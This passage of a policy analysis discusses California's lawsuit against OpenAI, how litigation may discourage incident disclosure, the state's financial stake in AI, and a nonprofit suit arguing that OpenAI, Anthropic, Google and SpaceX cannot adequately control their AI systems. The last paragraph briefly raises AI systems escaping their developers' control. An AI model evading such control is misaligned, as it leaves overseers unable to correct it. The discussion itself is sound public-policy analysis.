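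The case may also make developers more reluctant to look for problems. If OpenAI suffers more for being open about 80 incidents than a rival does for keeping quiet, companies may keep fewer records and limit what assessors can see. Compulsory incident reporting reduces this danger by making it illegal to hide incidents. Courts and legislators could also reduce penalties for companies that disclose incidents promptly, while still holding them responsible for the harm.

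California has its own financial interest in the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway after a public failure, but the state's dependence on the industry might still make officials less willing to act on an assessor's warning before anything has gone wrong.

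The campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits want more than better safeguards. A few days before California sued OpenAI, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, which relays a MediaPost report. They argue that the companies cannot adequately control the systems they build. If a court agreed to hear that argument in full, it would need evidence about all four companies' controls, and independent assessors with inside access would be among the few outsiders able to provide it.
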